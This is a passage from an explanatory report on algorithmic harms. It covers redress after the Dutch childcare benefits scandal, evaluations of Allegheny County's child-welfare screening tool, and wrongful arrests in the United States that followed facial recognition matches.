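Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, which seems right. A high score led to a review but did not itself create a debt. The Eindhoven parents came under suspicion because of their agency, and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined a parent with a missing receipt however officials had picked the file. If staff numbers limited how many files officials could check, scrapping the model would mostly have changed which parents they checked. The model's own effect was to direct a harsh law towards foreigners and the poor. Removing nationality from the score in 2018 left that law unchanged, and a parent could still lose a full year's benefit until the court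 changed course a year later.

### Children placed outside the home

Critics often say that the scandal led to children being taken from their parents. By late 2022, Statistics Netherlands had counted 2,090 children whom the authorities had placed outside the home since 2015 and whose parents were recognised victims. Its first count, a year earlier, was 1,115. Much of the increase came from the state recognising more parents as victims, which added past placements to the count.

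The count does not establish that the debts caused the placements. Statistics Netherlands also compared the victims' families with similar families unaffected by the scandal, and did not find that being a victim made child protection measures more likely. Many of the victims' families already had low incomes or a single parent, and such families come into contact with child protection more often. The comparison is better evidence of the average effect than the count is, but it depends on how well the researchers matched the families, and it cannot rule out that some parents lost their children because of the debts. Members of parliament later debated criticism of an inquiry by youth protection agencies into their own role in the affair (Tweede Kamer, *Kritiek op het onderzoek van de jeugdbescherming naar de eigen rol*).

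The evidence on suicides is thinner in the Netherlands than in Australia. Relatives and politicians have linked deaths to the scandal, but there seems to be no official count and no findings on individual deaths like the Royal Commission's. In May 2025 two organisations began a preliminary study of the mental wellbeing of affected parents and young people, according to a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate. The study may help identify who needs support, but estimating whether the debts increased suicides would require a comparison with similar unaffected families.

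### Dutch redress in 2026

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and compensation is still unfinished. By the end of 2025, officials had assessed every application for recognition as a victim, more than 69,000 in total, and accepted more than 40,000. According to a February 2026 letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, each recognised parent received at least €30,000, and €40,400 on average. A progress report by the responsible state secretary, Palmen (2026), also covers schemes for children, former partners and bereaved relatives.

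Parents whose losses were larger can claim more, but these claims are being processed slowly. The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In September, Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that one foundation handling these claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675. In an October letter reproduced in 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), Palmen also blamed the pace of objections. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that the government also sent parliament a bill that month, which would set clearer deadlines for municipal support and give parents abroad the same terms as those in the Netherlands.

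Court rulings may increase the state's costs. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by the children of one victim. It treated the children as injured in their own right, whether or not they had been removed from home. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, questioned the government about the ruling on 3 December.

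### Irregular pay and foreign nationality

Robodebt's rule did not use race or nationality. A student with a summer job and a laid-off miner would get the same false debt if their earnings followed the same pattern. The debts still fell on people with casual or interrupted work who had needed welfare. The Federal Court noted that many of them were poorly equipped to challenge a debt. The burden may also have fallen unevenly by race. The National Indigenous Times headline *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities* points to that concern, but it reports a warning and does not measure the effect.

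The Dutch model singled people out more directly. Two parents with the same income, childcare and receipts could get different scores because one of them was not Dutch. Families with a migrant background are overrepresented among the recognised victims, but this cannot be attributed to the model alone, because the fraud teams also chose whom to pursue.

The two systems need different safeguards. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Anyone who had seen Robodebt's rules could have found the flaw with simple arithmetic. For a self-learning model like the Dutch one, experts would also have to compare scores and errors across groups, because the model may still use proxies for nationality after that field is removed.

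## People flagged as suspects: Allegheny County and facial recognition

Officials reviewed the files that the Dutch model flagged, but they could not see why it had flagged them. Allegheny County and American police departments also defend their software by pointing to human review. They say the software only raises a suspicion, and a trained person decides whether to investigate the family or arrest the suspect. The evidence for that defence is much better in Allegheny County than in policing.

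### What the Allegheny score predicts

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 calls a year from people worried about a child. Many concern a family's need for help such as housing rather than abuse, according to Allegheny County (2025). The county must investigate reports that describe physical or sexual abuse. It can choose whether to investigate the rest, which may concern truancy, an unsafe home or a parent's drug use. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported more than 10,000 such calls in 2016, the year the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help its call screeners choose which to investigate.

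The tool searches Allegheny County's data warehouse for the people named in a call. The county says the warehouse combines more than 20 sources, which include records of earlier child-protection cases, jail, juvenile probation, and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. A statistical model uses these records to estimate the chance that the county will place the child outside the home within two years. The tool converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score of any child in the household. For most calls the score is only advice, but at the top of the scale an investigation is the default unless a supervisor overrides it. The caseworker who then visits the family does not see the score.

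Eubanks objects that removal from home is a poor proxy for abuse. If caseworkers and judges have been too quick to remove the children of poor or Black families, the model will rate those families as dangerous. The model's first version also predicted repeat calls, which a hostile neighbour can make at will. Eubanks calls the system "poverty profiling" because its data warehouse mainly covers people who use public services. It records a mother's drug treatment at a public clinic, for example, but not at a private clinic she pays for herself.

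County officials told the Post-Gazette that the algorithm would assist human decisions, not replace them. They also point out that a high score leads to a visit, not a removal. That is true, but an investigation is frightening in itself and is the usual first step towards removal. The officials' reply also doesn't address the gap in the records.

The tool's designers have a better answer to the complaint about proxies. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan et al., 2020) compared the tool's scores with hospital records and found that children with the highest scores had injuries at about three times the rate of children with low scores. The scores therefore reflect real danger as well as any official habits.

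### Whether the score improved decisions

The county commissioned two Stanford researchers, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, to compare screening before and after the tool was introduced. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office* (2019) found modest benefits. Screeners became somewhat better at choosing families who turned out to need further help, and slightly worse at choosing which calls to close. The gap in the rate of opened cases between Black and white children narrowed. But the researchers judged an investigation well chosen mainly if the agency then took further action, so their measure again depended on official decisions. A before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the agency.

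The Associated Press reported in 2022 that in the tool's first two years, 32.5% of Black children reported for neglect scored high enough to be investigated by default, compared with 20.8% of white children. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) draws on four years of decisions and interviews with screeners. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. The screeners, who disagreed with the score about a third of the time, reduced the gap to 9 points. County officials called the comparison hypothetical because the county never relies on the tool alone to make decisions.

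Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, instead compared screeners' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and found that racial gaps narrowed. Two of the three designed the tool, so the finding warrants some caution. Both results can still be right, because workers with the score may treat Black and white families more equally than workers without it, even though the score alone would treat them less equally than either group of workers.

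*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 ACLU audit by Gerchick and colleagues, examined choices that the tool's designers presented as technical. One was to show the highest score in a household, which tends to raise the scores of large families. Old records of jail or juvenile probation can also keep counting against parents who have no way to remove them. The audit criticised the use of mental health records too, and the Associated Press reported in January 2023 that the US Justice Department was looking into possible discrimination against disabled parents. The audit shows that the county could have built a tool with smaller racial gaps, but it did not measure whether children were safer or families worse off under the existing one.

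In *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (2022), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills measured children's safety in a randomized trial of a tool similar to Allegheny's in a Colorado county. Workers saw the score for some calls, chosen at random, but not for others. Children whose scores were shown later had significantly fewer hospital visits for injuries. The workers had not simply investigated more of the highest-scoring children. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score let them concentrate on details of the allegation that the model did not have. Because the trial was randomized, this is the best evidence on any of the systems critics cite. However, it comes from one county, and Allegheny's tool and rules are different.

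A child-protection hotline can ruin a life by missing a child in danger or by having a family investigated needlessly. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 calls include 50 children who will be badly hurt unless someone visits, and the county can investigate 400 calls. Choosing at random would reach about 20 of the 50. A score that reached 35 could protect another 15 children with the same number of visits, though 365 families would still go through an investigation that found no such danger. Halving the number of visits would spare many of those families but miss more of the children. The evaluations give reason to doubt that scrapping the score would make children safer, but none of them counted wrongful removals, so they don't show how many families it has broken up without cause.

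The county's website still describes the tool as helping its screeners.

### From a picture to a warrant

The number of candidates a police search returns depends on the software's settings and on the size of the database. Suppose the database holds 10 million faces, and the software wrongly matches one pair of different people in every million pairs it compares. A single search makes 10 million comparisons, so it will return about ten innocent people:

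10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

The detective has about eleven candidates if the culprit is also in the database, and only innocent candidates otherwise. Florida's police system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a Florida man named Robert Dillon. At the same error rate, a search there would produce about 38 false matches, and usually more if the picture were blurry.

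The software gives each candidate a similarity score, which police can easily misread. WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reports that a Jacksonville deputy matched Jalil Richardson to a car thief "with 85 percent accuracy". Such a score measures how closely two sets of numbers agree. A score of 85% does not mean an 85% chance that the pictures show the same person, because that chance also depends on how many other people in the database look like the thief.

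Detectives often show a witness a line-up of the candidate's photograph and photographs of people who resemble the candidate. Because the software chose the candidate for resembling the culprit, an innocent candidate will usually look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up. When the witness picks that face, the detective can tell a magistrate that two sources agree, although the witness has largely repeated the software's mistake. According to the ACLU, witnesses picked the wrong person from such line-ups in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests it knows of.

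### Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The fullest account of the investigation is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), written for Williams's lawsuit. It is one side's version, but statements by the police chief and a state examiner support important parts of it.

The police did nothing for five months. In March 2019 a detective sent a still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police for a facial recognition search. The still was dark and blurred, with the face turned away and partly hidden by the cap. The software returned hundreds of possible matches, and a trained examiner picked out Williams, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). She later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern". His picture came from an expired driving licence, and the search did not return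 his current licence photo as a likely match. In their report, the state police warned in capital letters that the result was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest.

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. He tried to arrange a line-up with staff from the Shinola shop, but the company did not want them to have to appear in court, so he turned to a security contractor who had only watched the video. Another detective had told her about the facial recognition match, and she picked Williams while comparing the line-up with a still from the video. In his request for a warrant, Bussa wrote that she had identified Williams and that facial recognition had produced a "hit". He left out that she had not witnessed the theft and that the still was of poor quality. A sergeant from the timekeeping office signed the request, prosecutors authorised it and a magistrate issued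 the warrant.

Officers arrested Williams on his front lawn on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours in a dirty, overcrowded cell. He had been driving home from work at the time of the theft.

The software wrongly listed Williams, who was innocent, as a possible match. People then chose him from hundreds of candidates, held a line-up without an eyewitness and withheld the weaknesses of both steps from the magistrate. James Craig, the police chief at the time, called it "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The arrest depended on the false match as well as the sloppy work, because nothing else connected Williams to the shop and the police would almost certainly never have looked at him without the search.

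Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to new rules in a settlement dated 28 June 2024 in the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* sets out the rules. Police may not hold a line-up based on a facial recognition match alone, and a match plus a line-up is never enough for a warrant. They must not tell witnesses about a match, and two supervisors must approve each warrant request. The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used the technology to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

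### The other known arrests

Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (April 2026) counted 14 publicly known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States. By June there were 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). At least three of the arrests took place in 2025. In one, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

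The total depends on which cases are included. The Washington Post includes Jason Vernau, but the ACLU's list does not. The software correctly matched him to a man in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. The ACLU's list also omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024.

| Person | Police who sought the arrest | Time in jail |
|---|---|---|
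| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis, Missouri | 16 months |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland forces | 6 months |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | nearly 6 months |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville, Florida | nearly 3 months |
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | 10 days |

Gatlin's detention is the longest on the ACLU's list. He could not pay a $75,000 bond and, according to The Washington Post, later went back to jail for cutting off an ankle monitor. ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026) reports that he spent about two years in jail. Francisco Arteaga, whose case is associated with an AI Incident Database entry, reportedly spent four years in jail after a match, but the ACLU does not count him among the wrongful arrests.

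The evidence of physical injury is limited. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police held her for 11 hours in 2023. According to her lawsuit, she had contractions in the cell and a hospital later treated her for dehydration. Harvey Murphy Jr., who is not on the ACLU's list, makes the gravest allegation. He sued two retailers in 2024, alleging that their facial recognition wrongly identified him as a robber and that three men beat and sexually assaulted him in a Houston jail. Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). An armed arrest can kill an innocent person, but none of the 15 is known to have died that way. Some suffered other lasting losses, including Richardson, who lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

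Nobody knows how many other people police have wrongly arrested after a match. The Washington Post found that most departments don't have to report their searches, and that only seven states explicitly require police or prosecutors to disclose them. In their paperwork, police often write only that someone "has been identified". The Post could assess the practice at 23 departments, and 15 of them had arrested people without independent evidence. That does not mean that most of those people were innocent. An innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never be counted, and other cases can take years to become public. Maryland's error over Kimberlee Williams became public almost five years after her arrest. The number of searches is also unknown, so even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not give an error rate.

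There is also no good comparison of facial recognition with older methods. Mistaken witnesses contributed to 986 of the US convictions that have ended in exoneration since 1989, more than a quarter of the total. Police might have relied on similar witnesses in some of the facial recognition cases if the software had not existed. But police got Gatlin's and Robert Williams's names only because software searched a database of strangers.

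### Errors by race

Seven of the eight people The Washington Post identified were Black. Most of those on the ACLU's longer list are too, though Dillon, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams are white. The pattern is consistent with bias in the software but cannot prove it, because three of the arrests took place in Detroit, where most residents are Black, and police mugshot databases reflect whom the police have arrested before.

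Laboratory tests are better evidence of bias. In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, reported that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. False matches could be 100 times as common for people from some countries as for people from others. Those results are for older software, and NIST's data, which now run to 2026, show lasting gains in accuracy. NIST also warns of the risk of using outdated algorithms. The top-ranked programs now show very small racial differences, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

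Police do not always use the top-ranked programs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind Britain's Police National Database, using good photographs of 401 people and about 180,000 custody pictures. At a strict cut-off the program returned no false matches, but it found the right person only 92% of the time. At a looser cut-off, searches for people who were not in the database produced these results:

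| Person searched for | Searches that returned a wrong person |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page explains how such gaps can arise even with clear pictures. An algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another, so at the same cut-off the first group gets more false matches. A stricter cut-off can remove the false matches, but it gives detectives fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system for that reason. The Home Office has since bought an algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

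### When human review works

A technical fault made Allegheny's screening tool show wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could do this because they had other information, including what the caller had said about the child.

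Robert Williams's case had more reviewers, but none of them caught the false match. The examiner and the contractor compared the same poor picture with his face, and the sergeant, prosecutors and magistrate relied on a summary of others' conclusions. More people looking at two similar faces would not have helped much. In simulated tasks, professional examiners make mistakes about 30% of the time, according to the ACLU's filing for Dillon. An alibi, a phone's location or a fingerprint can expose a false match because it does not depend on how anyone looks. Federal investigators gathered such evidence when they used facial recognition after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Woodbridge police arrested Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

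Written policies have often failed to make detectives look for such evidence. Police policy in Florence already treated a match as only a lead when a detective had Osorio arrested for cheque fraud. Osorio later showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to shield the detective from personal liability.
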